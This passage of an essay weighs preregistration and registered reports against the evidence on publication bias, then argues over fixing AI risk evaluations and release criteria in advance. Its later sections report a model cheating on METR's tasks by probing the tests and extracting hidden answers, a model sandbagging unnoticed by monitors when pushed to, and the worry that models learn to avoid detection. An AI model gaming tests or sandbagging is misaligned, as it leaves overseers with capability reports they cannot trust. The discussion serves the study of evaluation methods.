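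People who build mathematical models of the mind have particular doubts about preregistration. According to *Don't Interfere with my Art*, some speakers at the Psychonomic Society's 59th annual meeting suggested that exploratory model building gains little or nothing from it, which started an argument online. One modeller, in the Psychonomic Society's *Prediction, pre-specification and transparency*, finds preregistration most troublesome as a record of what a researcher knew at each stage. A modeller may try several different kinds of model on the same problem, and can't easily write down in advance how each attempt will shape the next.

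There is little evidence on whether the format has reduced exploration. O'Mahony found no hypothesis in 18% of registered reports, which suggests that journals don't require one, and reviewers in an earlier study rated registered reports about as novel as standard papers. Neither finding covers exploratory studies that researchers never started because they expected a journal to require a hypothesis. The risk to exploration seems small while registered reports are one option among several, but it would be larger if journals followed Haeffel's advice and made them the default.

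## Whether a registered plan is enough without a promise to publish

Preregistration usually includes only one part of a registered report, the fixed plan, so comparing the two shows how much the other parts matter. If preregistered studies had as few positive results as registered reports, it would be hard to justify making researchers wait months for a Stage 1 decision.

Even if all authors followed their registered plans, the rate of positive findings should not fall to 44%, because editors could still reject negative results. Two of the earlier examples of how 44% could become 96% show how far the rate might fall. In one, authors turn half of their negative studies positive, and editors publish the remaining negative ones one-ninth as often as positive ones. If preregistration stopped authors from converting results but editors behaved as before, the rate would fall only to 88%. In the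 other, authors convert four-fifths and editors publish the remaining negative studies one-third as often as positive ones, so the same change would lower the rate to 70%.

### Preregistered studies in psychology

An early comparison seemed encouraging. Schäfer and Schwarz (2019), in *The Meaningfulness of Effect Sizes in Psychological Research*, drew 900 articles at random from 90 psychology journals and compared them with all 93 usable preregistered articles they could find. From each article they took the first result that bore on its main question. That result was significant in 79% of the ordinary articles and 64% of the preregistered ones. The median correlation was 0.36 in the ordinary articles and 0.16 in the preregistered ones.

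Only 16 of the 93 preregistered articles said they were registered reports, so registered reports cannot account for much of the difference in effect size. Their average correlation was 0.18, compared with 0.22 for the other preregistered articles and 0.40 for articles that were not preregistered.

Replications are a bigger problem, because they made up 55% of the preregistered articles. Suppose preregistered original studies were significant just as often as ordinary articles, 79% of the time. For the overall rate to be 64%, the replications would then have to succeed about 52% of the time, which is close to the success rate that Tyner and colleagues found in their large replication project. So replications alone could explain the whole 15-point gap.

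The effect sizes are hard to compare too. Preregistered studies more often compared separate groups of people, a design that tends to give smaller correlations than testing the same people twice. They also had larger samples, with a median of 268 people against 89. With 89 people, a correlation must reach about 0.21 to be significant, whereas with 268 it needs to reach only 0.12. If journals favour significant results, they will publish larger correlations from the smaller studies, even when the underlying effects are the same.

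In *Effectiveness of Preregistration in Psychology*, van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues matched each of 193 preregistered studies to an ordinary study from the same year with an overlapping reference list. The preregistered studies had earned a badge from a journal or a prize from the Center for Open Science, and none were registered reports. On average, 69% of the results were positive in the preregistered studies and 68% in the ordinary ones. The preregistered studies had somewhat smaller effects, but the difference was not significant.

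This is the best evidence that preregistration alone doesn't lower the positive rate, but a moderate effect is still possible. If the true rate for ordinary studies is 68%, the team's 99% confidence interval puts the preregistered rate between about 55% and 79%. The interval rules out a drop as large as the 52-point gap between standard and registered reports, but not a drop of ten points.

The team also had to count results differently in the two groups. For a preregistered study, they looked up the result for each hypothesis in the plan. An ordinary study has no plan, so they counted every result that the authors hadn't labelled as exploratory or as a check on the method. This brings in minor comparisons that the authors may not have expected to succeed, and probably explains why the ordinary studies had a rate of positive results so far below the usual 90% or more. If a stricter count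 of real hypotheses had given the ordinary studies a higher rate, preregistration would have looked more effective.

The count also omits planned hypotheses that the paper never mentions. An author who drops two failed predictions and reports one success therefore scores 100%. *Selective Hypothesis Reporting in Psychology*, which compared preregistrations with the published articles, calls selective reporting of hypotheses "problematically common". It did not find sufficient evidence that added or changed hypotheses were more likely to be significant than faithfully reported ones, so it isn't clear how much selective reporting inflates the rate.

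Preregistered studies tended to have more statistical power, with a median of 216 participants compared with 116 in ordinary studies. Larger studies detect more real effects, which could have hidden a fall in false positives, but the comparison gave the same result when the team adjusted for sample size.

### A registry that reviews plans and posts results

The Koestler Parapsychology Unit at the University of Edinburgh has run a registry for studies of psychic ability since 2012. Wiseman and Watt (2026, *Study preregistration*) report that the registered studies supported 16 of their 100 hypotheses, while unregistered studies in the same journals over the same period supported 95 of 204 (46.6%).

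These are shares of hypotheses, and one experiment may test several. Of the registered experiments, 33% supported at least one hypothesis, compared with 63% of the unregistered ones. The difference is still large and highly significant.

The Edinburgh registry's administrators review every plan for a confirmatory study, meaning one that tests a stated hypothesis, and have asked for changes to almost all of them. They then post the plan on a public website, and the researcher can't withdraw it once testing has begun. They also ask for the results and post those, whether or not a journal has published the study. Wiseman and Watt conclude that registries reduce bias only when they involve a good deal of scrutiny and openness.

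That conclusion goes a little beyond the evidence, because the registry both reviews plans and makes results public. Reviewers may have made p-hacking harder by closing gaps in the plans. But the registered group also includes results that never had to get past a journal editor, while every study in the unregistered group did. The comparison therefore can't separate the two effects. In practice, the registry is closer to a registered report than to ordinary preregistration.

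Registration doesn't remove every problem. If nobody has psychic powers, about five of the 100 registered hypotheses should be supported by chance, but 16 were (confidence interval 9% to 25%). The excess was also spread across experiments. Fourteen of the 42 registered experiments supported at least one hypothesis, when about five would be expected to by chance.

A fixed plan can't correct a badly run experiment. If a volunteer in a telepathy study can glimpse the card she is meant to identify, the planned analysis will still produce a positive result. Missing results may also have raised the rate. Of 53 confirmatory studies, 38 had posted results by November 2025, eight had yet to report, and researchers had discontinued five. Watt helped found the registry and runs it, and she and Wiseman coded the studies themselves. However, a coding error would have to be very large to produce a 30-point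 gap.

### Registered trials in economics

Economists often register a randomized trial without saying how they will analyse it. The American Economic Association's registry requires a few basic details, but a full analysis plan is optional. *Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?* (Brodeur, Cook and colleagues, 2024) could therefore compare trials with and without a plan. It uses 15,992 test statistics from 314 articles in 15 leading journals. Researchers had preregistered 83 of the trials, and 44 of those had an analysis plan.

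The team looked mainly at results close to the threshold for significance. Without bias, a result should be about as likely to land just above the threshold as just below it, so a surplus just above suggests that authors or editors have been selecting for significance. The surplus was about as large in preregistered trials as in the others. The team also used a second method to estimate how much more likely a significant result was to be published than a non-significant one. The estimate was 1.65 times as likely for preregistered trials and 1.67 times for the others.

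Preregistered trials with an analysis plan looked better than those without one. Their share of near-threshold results on the significant side was about 10 percentage points lower. The publication advantage of a significant result was 1.38 with a plan and 2.09 without one.

This is weak evidence for detailed plans because the trials with plans did no better than unregistered ones on the near-threshold test. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that the result may reflect differences between the researchers who choose each option. For example, some of the association's journals require registration, so the economists who register without a plan may include some who only want to satisfy the journal. The analysis of plans was also exploratory.

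Trials in these journals had relatively little bias to remove. About half of all the results were null, compared with a psychology literature in which 96% of results were positive. The team also counted a trial as preregistered if the researchers registered it any time before it ended, and only 29 of the articles described trials registered before they began.

Studies registered without a promise to publish may also never be published. In *Beyond Publication Bias*, Hoces de la Guardia, Miguel and colleagues (2026) traced hypotheses that economists had entered in the same registry and found that 58% had no available result eight or nine years later. Of the results they could find, 64% were null.

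The team then tested ways to get researchers to release the missing results. It randomly assigned researchers to receive either no message or one of several kinds of request. An email with a blank form had no effect on how many results became available. An email with a form the team had already filled in, showing which results it had found and which were missing, raised the share of hypotheses with results by about six percentage points. Also offering money or a research assistant made no further difference.

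About two-thirds of the newly recovered results were null, roughly the same share as before. If researchers had been hiding mainly null results, that share should have been higher. This suggests that the missing results in economics are not especially likely to be null, although the team recovered only a small part of them. The most common reason researchers gave for having no result to report was that the programme had gone ahead but nobody had collected the data, which an editor's promise to publish would not fix.

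### Why the comparisons disagree

| Comparison | Did outsiders review the plan? | Did results become public whatever they showed? | Positive, registered | Positive, unregistered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van den Akker and colleagues, psychology | No | No | 69% | 68% |
| Schäfer and Schwarz, psychology | Mostly no | Mostly no | 64% | 79% |
| Wiseman and Watt, parapsychology | Yes | Mostly yes | 16% | 46.6% |
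| Scheel and colleagues, registered reports in psychology | Yes | Yes | 44% | 96% |

The two large gaps come from the comparisons in which outsiders reviewed the plan and the results usually became public. A 2021 study by Toth and colleagues, which Wiseman and Watt summarize, found an intermediate gap, with 48% positive results in preregistered studies and 66% in others. Its preregistered group included both registered reports and ordinary preregistrations.

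We would expect this pattern if a plan alone does little, but four comparisons that each count differently can't establish that. The unregistered rates in the table range from 46.6% to 96%, and only part of that range can reflect real differences between fields. To find out how much the extra parts of a registered report add, researchers would have to count positive findings in preregistered studies and registered reports by the same rule. The Global Flourishing Study trial described earlier, which randomly assigns researchers to one or the other, could eventually allow this comparison if enough researchers finish.

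### How closely researchers follow their plans

Preregistration may also do little because researchers don't stick to their plans. In *Comparing dream to reality*, Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021) examined all 23 articles that had earned a preregistration badge from *Psychological Science* between February 2015 and November 2017. They couldn't use 11 of the articles' 38 plans, either because it was unclear which document was the final version or because the plan lacked basic details such as the statistical analysis.

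Of the remaining 27 studies, two followed their plans completely and one disclosed all its departures. The other 24 had at least one departure that the authors didn't fully disclose. These departures were most common in the statistical analysis (13 studies) and the rules for excluding participants (12 studies). It is easy to p-hack by changing either one. For example, leaving out a few participants whose data don't fit the hypothesis can make a result significant.

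However, the count includes trivial changes. In one study the authors planned to test 80 children and accidentally tested 81, which they reported. The team gave authors the benefit of the doubt when a plan was vague, so a researcher who wrote "we will use a regression model" was unlikely to be counted as departing from it. A high rate of departures is therefore partly a sign that the plans were precise, since precise plans are easier to break.

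Later studies found a similar problem. Van den Akker and colleagues compared 300 preregistrations with the published papers and found discrepancies in how authors defined their variables, collected data and drew conclusions. *The potential of preregistration in psychology* reports that papers did not become more consistent with their plans over time. Medical researchers have had decades more practice with registration, yet the published main outcome differs from the registered one in around a third of registered clinical trials, according to studies that Wiseman and Watt cite.

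Researchers who record the brain's electrical activity from the scalp have especially many choices to make, including which electrodes to use, which stretch of time to analyse and how to remove the traces of blinking. In *A registered report of preregistration practices in studies of electroencephalogram (EEG)*, Clayson, Carbine and colleagues examined how closely researchers in this field followed their registrations. The Transmitter's *Null and Noteworthy* reports that they found 385 registered studies, 92 of which had led to published papers. Only 15 of the 92 followed the registration fully, and on average a paper matched 60% of the registered details.

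Clayson attributes this to busy researchers neglecting to report small changes that they expect to make no difference, rather than to fraud. He points out that nobody knows how much many of these changes affect the results. The sample also includes registered reports, so in-principle acceptance evidently doesn't guarantee that authors will follow a plan exactly, although the published figures don't show whether they follow it more closely than authors who only preregister.

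Stage 2 reviewers of a registered report have both the accepted protocol and the finished paper, and their job includes comparing them. To earn the *Psychological Science* badge, authors only had to declare that a plan existed and say where it was. Readers of a registered report can repeat the reviewers' check only if the journal has released the accepted protocol. Hardwicke and Ioannidis found in 2018 that journals often had not done so, even though the format depends on a fixed plan.

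### A retracted paper about the benefits of rigour

In November 2023, *Nature Human Behaviour* published *High replicability of newly discovered social-behavioural findings is achievable*, by John Protzko, Brian Nosek and colleagues. Four laboratories each contributed new findings, 16 in total, and then tried to replicate them with about 1,500 participants at a time. The replications succeeded 86% of the time, compared with about half in earlier projects. Protzko and his colleagues credited practices such as preregistration, large samples and openness about methods.

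Joseph Bak-Coleman and Berna Devezer then checked the paper's own preregistration. The laboratories had registered the individual experiments but not the analysis behind the claim in the title, even though the paper said they had. The project was originally set up to study the tendency of effects to shrink when scientists repeat an experiment. Its design also allowed for the unusual possibility that observing an effect weakens it.

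The editors retracted the paper in September 2024, citing the false statement about preregistration. They also concluded that the team had misdescribed the project's original purpose and had chosen outcomes and analyses with knowledge of the data. The authors agreed to the retraction because of the incorrect statement but disputed the other criticisms. The team included some of the best-known advocates of preregistration, so ignorance of the rules is an unlikely explanation.

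The claim would have been shaky even with a perfect plan. Every finding in the project got the rigorous treatment, so there was no control group. The laboratories also chose which discoveries to submit, by their own criteria, after pilot studies. A referee of an earlier version pointed out that the high success rate might simply mean they had picked solid findings. The team responded by asking 1,180 people to predict the outcomes, and showed that its findings were no easier to guess than those from an earlier project in which half had failed. That makes it less likely that the findings were obvious, but a laboratory can have good private reasons to trust a surprising finding.

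The retraction shows that a statement that a study was preregistered has little value until somebody reads the plan. It doesn't show that preregistration fails to improve replicability. Stage 1 reviewers would have had the plan before the results existed, and could have asked why it contained no test of the main claim and no comparison group.

### Hiding the results from reviewers

Unlike preregistration, results-blind review constrains the journal rather than the researcher. The researcher finishes the study, but the journal's reviewers see only the introduction and methods when they decide whether to accept the paper, so they can't favour a positive result. The researcher does know the results, and may already have p-hacked the analysis or rewritten the hypothesis to fit them.

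Preregistration therefore restrains only authors, while results-blind review restrains only editors. The two examples from the start of this section show how we could use this difference to find out whether authors or editors cause more of the bias. The table assumes that each restraint works perfectly and that only editors suppress negative results.

| What authors and editors do | Standard report | Fixed plan only | Results-blind review only | Both |
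|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authors convert half of negative studies; editors publish the rest one-ninth as often | 96% | 88% | 72% | 44% |
| Authors convert four-fifths; editors publish the rest one-third as often | 96% | 70% | 89% | 44% |

Editors and reviewers would be the bigger source of bias toward positive findings if results-blind papers had a much lower positive rate than preregistered ones, and authors would be if the reverse were true. Nobody seems to have collected enough results-blind papers to tell. When the journal *Comparative Political Studies* invited manuscripts without results for a special issue, it received 19 and accepted three.

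Older evidence suggests that reviewers do care about results. In a 1977 experiment, the psychologist Michael Mahoney sent 75 reviewers versions of a manuscript with identical methods but different findings. They judged it more harshly when the findings contradicted their own theoretical views. Stage 1 review prevents this because reviewers assess the study without seeing its findings.

But Franco and her colleagues found that researchers had never written up most of their null results, and that once a study was written up, its result made no significant difference to its chance of publication. Hiding results from reviewers could therefore get the unwritten studies published only indirectly, by persuading researchers that a null result was worth writing up. Many who had abandoned a null result said they saw no chance of publishing it, so some might change their minds.

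Results-blind review also avoids the wait for a Stage 1 decision. A student with a one-year grant could preregister her study, run it straight away, and then submit the paper with its results removed. She would have a fixed plan, and the editor couldn't reject the paper because of a null result. But she would lose the reviewers' advice on the design and have to do all the work before knowing whether anybody would publish it.

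## The case for fixing AI risk evaluations and their decision criteria in advance

Companies that build advanced AI models are in a similar position to the psychologist with the walking experiment. Before releasing a model, many of them run dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether it could enable serious harm, for example by breaking into a computer network or guiding a novice through making a biological weapon. The company usually designs the test, runs it and interprets the result, and it earns money if it decides the model is safe enough to release.

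The main difference from psychology is that a company testing its own model for danger hopes for a negative result. A weak test that misses a real effect hurts a psychologist who wants to show that walking improves memory, but it helps a company that wants to show its model is harmless. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *Reproducibility*, recommend preregistration, larger samples and the publication of negative results for AI research as a whole, so that policymakers can tell solid findings from noise. In tests for danger, though, positive results are the most likely to go unreported.

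### From a test to a release decision

Developers usually start from a threat model, which describes who might misuse the AI and how. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of dangerous capabilities, gives the example of a small group trying to make a dangerous pathogen. The group has about $15,000, and no member has more than an undergraduate science degree. Many such groups would fail because they lack laboratory skill, so a model that could give them expert advice would be worrying.

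The developer can't ask volunteers to make a pathogen, so it uses a substitute, such as questions about laboratory experiments that have gone wrong. It tries to bring out the model's full ability with good prompts, tools and sometimes extra training, which researchers call elicitation. It compares the score with a threshold, for instance the average score of human experts, and considers other evidence, such as what specialists got from the model in conversation. Then it decides whether to release the model, add safeguards or wait. METR (2025), a non-profit that tests AI models, describes a similar sequence in a template for developers' safety policies, in which the developer compares the assessed risk with predefined levels, then checks whether its safeguards are good enough for that level.

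A decision criterion is a rule, stated in advance, that ties a test result to one of these actions. For example, a developer might promise not to release a model that beats the average expert until outside testers have tried and failed to get round its safeguards. Without such a rule, a developer can decide after seeing an unwelcome result that it doesn't matter much.

Some policies leave room for this. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit concerned with AI risk, noted that the framework of the developer xAI did not explicitly define how the company makes release decisions. Under the framework, the benefits of release could also outweigh the risks found by a particular benchmark (a standard set of test tasks), so a bad score might not stop a release. The people who interpret the results may also have little time to do so. According to McCaslin and colleagues, they had only a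 few hours or days for some past releases.

### What a developer can change after seeing the results

A developer that has not fixed its plan can still change at least six things once the first scores are in.

- The model version. A developer can test an early version or the final one, with safeguards on or off. A model that refuses dangerous questions will score badly even if a determined user could get round the refusals.
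- The prompts and tools. Better instructions, web search, or software that helps the model work in steps can each raise a score. McCaslin and colleagues cite research in which single techniques of this kind made a model rival much larger ones.
- The number of attempts. A developer can report how often the model succeeds on the first try, or whether it ever succeeds in ten.
- The scoring. Somebody has to decide what to do with half-right answers, refusals and cheating, and whether a person or another AI model marks the answers.
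- Which tests count. If the model does alarmingly well on one test out of five, the developer can decide that this test was unrealistic.
- The threshold. A developer can compare the model with average experts, the best experts or an earlier model. If each model only has to be no worse than the last, the acceptable level of danger can creep upwards.

To see how much a single choice can matter, suppose a model succeeds on 10% of single attempts to break into a test network. If it gets ten independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is

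1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

If the developer's policy calls for extra safeguards once a model succeeds more than half the time, the model is far below the threshold with one attempt and above it with ten. Ten attempts are realistic if an attacker can keep trying with little effort or risk, and one is realistic if the first failure would set off an alarm. But a developer that chooses after seeing both figures will be tempted to pick the lower one.

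The 65% also assumes that every attempt has the same 10% chance. If the model always breaks into the same tenth of networks and never into the others, the figure stays at 10% however many attempts it makes. Most real cases probably lie in between, so the developer can't work out the ten-attempt figure from the one-attempt figure afterwards and has to decide beforehand how many attempts to run.

Choosing among several versions of a test can do as much damage in AI risk evaluations as p-hacking does in psychology. Suppose a model is dangerous, and any reasonable version of the test has an 80% chance of detecting this. If the developer runs five independent versions and relies on the most reassuring result, it has a 67% chance of missing the danger (1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67). As with p-hacking, the figure is lower if the versions overlap.

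Experiments on AI models are also quick and cheap to repeat. The psychologist has to recruit and pay another 260 people to repeat hers, whereas Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, points out that another run on an AI model takes seconds and costs pennies. Vaccaro compared 2,430 versions of an experiment on anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to drift towards a number they have just seen. The versions differed in such things as the language model, the instructions and the treatment of outliers. Depending on the version, the models showed strong human-like anchoring, none, or the reverse. Some of this variation may reflect real differences between models, but a researcher could have picked a few versions that agreed and presented them as a robust finding.

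Vaccaro studied behavioural experiments, not AI risk evaluations, and nobody seems to have counted how often developers choose the most reassuring version of a risk evaluation. McCaslin and colleagues cite evidence that companies have tried several variants of a model to do well on ordinary benchmarks, and that some reports give risk results only for models with safeguards already on. Psychologists have much stronger evidence, because they can compare registered reports, 44% of which had positive results, with standard reports, 96% of which did. No such comparison exists for AI. The case for fixing these choices in advance therefore rests mainly on developers having both a motive and an easy opportunity to make them after seeing the results.

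### How scoring changed the measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR (2026) published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in which one scoring choice changed the result more than twentyfold. METR gives models software tasks of different lengths, measured by how long a skilled person would need. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic set-up. In one task, it submitted intermediate work with hidden code that revealed information about the tests METR would use to mark it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways.

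| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* explained that the first figure puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, both made by OpenAI's rival Anthropic. The last figure is nearly seven working weeks. The middle figure is so uncertain because excluding the cheating attempts left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks.

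METR already had a rule to count cheating as failure, and this rule did what a registered plan is supposed to do. Without it, an evaluator could have chosen 11 hours to play down the model or 270 to advertise it. Because METR followed its standard method, readers have good reason to believe that it did not choose the 11.3 hours for convenience.

But the rule could not make the figure accurate. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure makes the model look less capable than it is if the model could also have done the task honestly. Counting it as a success probably makes the model look too capable. The interval of 5 to 40 hours doesn't include this uncertainty, because it was calculated with the scoring rule fixed. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

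A fuller plan could have included a quality check, like the psychologist's rule for a memory test that turns out too easy or too hard. An evaluator could register that it will not give a time horizon if a model cheats on more than a certain share of the long tasks. It could also state what it will do instead, such as repairing the tasks and testing again. An evaluator can decide in advance how much cheating would make the test worthless, even though nobody can list every way a model might cheat.

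METR based its conclusion on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models at software and research tasks, and therefore did not believe that the model had reached the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety policy. This may well be right, but fixing a decision criterion in advance would also have meant specifying which benchmark scores would lead to the opposite conclusion.

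The cheating could be interpreted in more than one way. METR found it somewhat reassuring that OpenAI had noticed and reported such behaviour, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. But METR said it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. Without an interpretation stated in advance, a developer could treat both results as good news, taking cheating as proof that its monitoring works and honesty as proof that its model is safe. METR has made it harder for itself to do this by saying how it might interpret a cleaner result before seeing one, although "could become more concerned" is a loose commitment.

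The arrangement also lacked anything like in-principle acceptance, and a scoring rule is not much use if the developer can stop the result from appearing. OpenAI had to review and approve METR's report before publication. METR's informal understanding was that the review was only about confidential information, and it says it changed none of its conclusions as a result. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

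### Proposals for stating interpretations beforehand

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models from several companies, already fixes part of its work in advance. Its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024) explains that staff write, review and approve the experiments and a draft report before they start setting up the model for testing. The draft includes the headline claims they expect to make. The institute calls this preregistration, but it also partly resembles a Stage 1 review, because research directors and outside advisers comment on the plan.

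Its reasons are mostly practical. Testers may have little time because a company is about to release the model. If they have already written the plan, everybody knows what the report will look like, there is less to do under pressure, and there is time to check the work. Developers should find these reasons fairly easy to accept, because the reasons don't imply that anybody is biased.

In 2024, the institute also described a longer-term ambition to link each dangerous capability to a set of tests and define in advance which results would be above the threshold. To set such a threshold, it would first have to work out how test scores relate to real harm.

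Testers at the institute register how they will choose their prompts and settings, then find the final ones by experimenting once they have access to the model. They tune the prompts on tasks that aren't in the test, so they can't keep adjusting a prompt until it happens to suit the test questions.

Vaccaro proposes a stricter template for experiments with AI agents. Researchers would register the exact model version, the full wording of every prompt, the settings that control randomness, the limits on retries, and how they will treat refusals and garbled answers. They would also disclose how many prompts and models they tried while developing the experiment. The template makes sense for studying how a model behaves under given conditions. But in a test for dangerous abilities, a prompt fixed before anybody has tried the model could easily miss abilities that a criminal would soon find. The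 institute's approach seems better for such tests, but Vaccaro's requirement to disclose earlier attempts would improve it.

Vaccaro also makes the evidence from psychology sound stronger than it is. She writes that preregistered studies tend to report smaller effects and more null results, but one study she cites, by van den Akker and colleagues, found almost no difference in the share of positive results. Another, by Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, examined registered reports, not preregistration alone.

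STREAM is aimed at the reports that developers publish with their models. McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society, and wrote 28 criteria for tests of chemical and biological capabilities. Two of the criteria concern what developers commit to in advance. For each test, developers should state which scores would indicate that the model has or lacks a dangerous capability, and whether they set these ranges before or after the run. For their overall conclusion, they should state what evidence would have changed it, and whether they had registered this publicly or with a credible third party. These two criteria are meant to stop developers from changing their standards to suit the results.

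In a hypothetical example, a developer sends five conditions to the British and American government institutes before testing, and promises to move the model to a higher risk level if the model meets at least three. The conditions include beating the average expert on two or more benchmarks, raising novices' performance by at least 30 percentage points, and letting testers get round the safeguards at least 40% of the time. An outsider could apply this rule to the results without trusting the developer's judgement. The developer could still change its interpretation later, but would have to acknowledge the change.

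STREAM covers only reporting, so a developer can satisfy it with a thorough account of a bad test. As the criterion is worded, a developer could get full marks by stating that it had registered nothing. That is still better than not mentioning registration, because readers would know that the developer was free to choose its interpretation afterwards.

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim et al., 2026) aims to bring scattered benchmark results together in a standard format. Its reporting framework, based on a review of 52 papers, includes preregistering the design and fixing a protocol before the run, but the cards leave these commitments to separate registries. Software fills in the cards from published material, and the team feared that more forms would put evaluators off, as they have in earlier schemes.

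The team's audit of about 102,000 published results shows how little readers can check. In 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure, at least one basic setting needed to reproduce the result was missing. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a result. Where several organizations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the team's 5% threshold about half the time. Academic papers also leave out settings. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) found that only 21.2% of full-text articles on reasoning models, which can work through a problem before answering, disclosed whether this feature was on. These figures cover evaluations in general, and danger tests may be better or worse documented. But they suggest that a registered plan would help simply by making people write the settings down.

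### What the EU Code requires developers to define in advance

The EU has turned part of this idea into official guidance. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives companies a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter covers only the most advanced models. The chairs who drafted it assumed it would apply to about 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of the text.

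A company that signs up must write a policy, called a Framework, which contains

- levels of risk, or "tiers", that are measurable and based on what a model can do, including at least one that the model has not reached;
- an explanation of how the company will use the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and why this is good enough;
- the safeguards it would need at each tier;
- an estimate of when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far;
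- the points in a model's development at which it will run lighter tests.

The company must also allow a safety margin, for instance because its testers may not have found everything the model can do. It may develop, release or use the model only if it finds the risks acceptable. If it doesn't, it must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess the risks again.

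The EU's Code of Practice requires AI companies to decide beforehand which capabilities would be unacceptable, which gives them a decision criterion. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* describes this as pre-commitment. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, argues that predefined risk tiers stop companies from adjusting their tolerance for risk just before a release. It also notes that companies choose the acceptable level themselves, so a company could accept a high level of risk.

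CSET's argument is a little too strong, because the deadlines in the Code don't depend on when testing starts. A company must confirm its Framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model, and at least two weeks before release. So it could see early test results before settling the tiers, like a psychologist writing her Stage 1 manuscript after looking at the data. A company with a Framework from an earlier model already has tiers, but it can revise them if it records what changed and why.

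The Framework is also much less detailed than a Stage 1 plan. Of the six choices listed earlier, the rules for the Framework clearly cover only the threshold, which a company can express as a general ability rather than a score on a particular test. The rules don't require the company to fix the number of attempts or the scoring. The company describes how it elicited and scored the model in a separate Model Report, which it sends to the EU's AI Office after the tests but before release. A company whose model succeeds on 10% of single attempts could therefore still decide after testing whether to count one attempt or ten.

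The Model Report does make it harder to hide an unfavourable run. It must include all evaluation results relevant to understanding the risks, with at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The company must also describe the foreseeable conditions under which its case for release would no longer hold. This is close to the question in STREAM about what would have changed the conclusion, except that the company answers it after it knows the results.

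The Code also has a partial equivalent of the promise to publish. After release, companies must give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is about as safe as one already assessed. A company normally cannot delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days. That is a firmer guarantee than METR had from OpenAI, but it comes too late to affect the original release decision.

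## The case that the format does not carry over to AI risk decisions

A registered plan could be useless for a company testing its own AI model, because the company's situation differs from a psychologist's. It usually hopes to find nothing, its tests go out of date quickly, nobody can promise that the model will be released, and the company may have to keep its methods secret. The company might also change its plan later. Anthropic and OpenAI both stated in advance what they would do if a model became dangerous, and both have since changed those commitments.

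### A weak test gives the company the result it wants

In psychology, the lower rate of positive results in registered reports is some evidence that they reduce bias. A similar drop in AI could mean the tests had got worse. Suppose developers test 20 models, 10 of which are dangerous. A good test, with 90% power and a 5% false-positive rate, flags 9 or 10 models. A weak test, with 20% power and the same false-positive rate, flags 2 or 3 and misses 8 of the dangerous ones. A developer could register the weak test months ahead, follow the plan exactly and publish everything.

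Other industries have relied on flawed safety evidence. McCaslin and colleagues mention Merck, which obscured worrying data about its drug Vioxx for five years, and tobacco companies, which used badly designed research to promote smoking as safe. A duty to publish would have exposed Merck's data, but it wouldn't have improved the tobacco studies.

A test can also be weak by accident. In 2024, Anthropic admitted that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers (Anthropic, 2026). It thought the risk of having seriously underestimated its models was low.

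The model might even weaken the test by deliberately doing badly on it, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, the company's most capable widely released model at the time, reports that Astra could do this without its monitors noticing. Researchers had pushed Astra to evade the monitors, so the result doesn't show that it would do so unprompted.

Part of the remedy is to make the developer prove safety instead of making others prove danger. Suppose a company considers a model dangerous if more than half of its attempts to break into a test network succeed, and this model's true success rate is 60%. The company runs ten independent attempts. If it calls the model dangerous only when the score is significantly above 50%, it needs at least nine successes, so it will miss the danger about 95% of the time. If it calls the model safe only when the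 score is significantly below 50%, it needs to see no more than one success, so it will wrongly clear the model about 0.2% of the time.

Under the second rule, small tests also hurt the developer. A model with a true success rate of 30% has a 15% chance of passing a test of ten attempts, but about a 99% chance of passing one of 100. So the developer has the same reason to run a large test as the psychologist has to recruit 130 people per group.

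OpenAI and Anthropic already do something like this. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI tightened its controls because it could not rule out that Astra had reached the company's highest danger level. Anthropic (2026) describes adding safeguards when it was unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold.

Putting the burden of proof on the developer solves the problem of small samples, but a model would still pass if it deliberately underperformed (sandbagging) or if testers prompted it badly. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy for dangerous capabilities, testers should either overcome sandbagging or assume a conservative upper limit for what the model can do. That is sensible, but someone still has to choose the limit.

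The reversed bias is therefore a good reason to demand strong tests, but only a weak reason to give up on specifying them in advance. The reversal is also only partial, because customers pay for many of the skills that make a model dangerous, and OpenAI did eventually announce that Astra had reached the highest level.

### Models outgrow the tests

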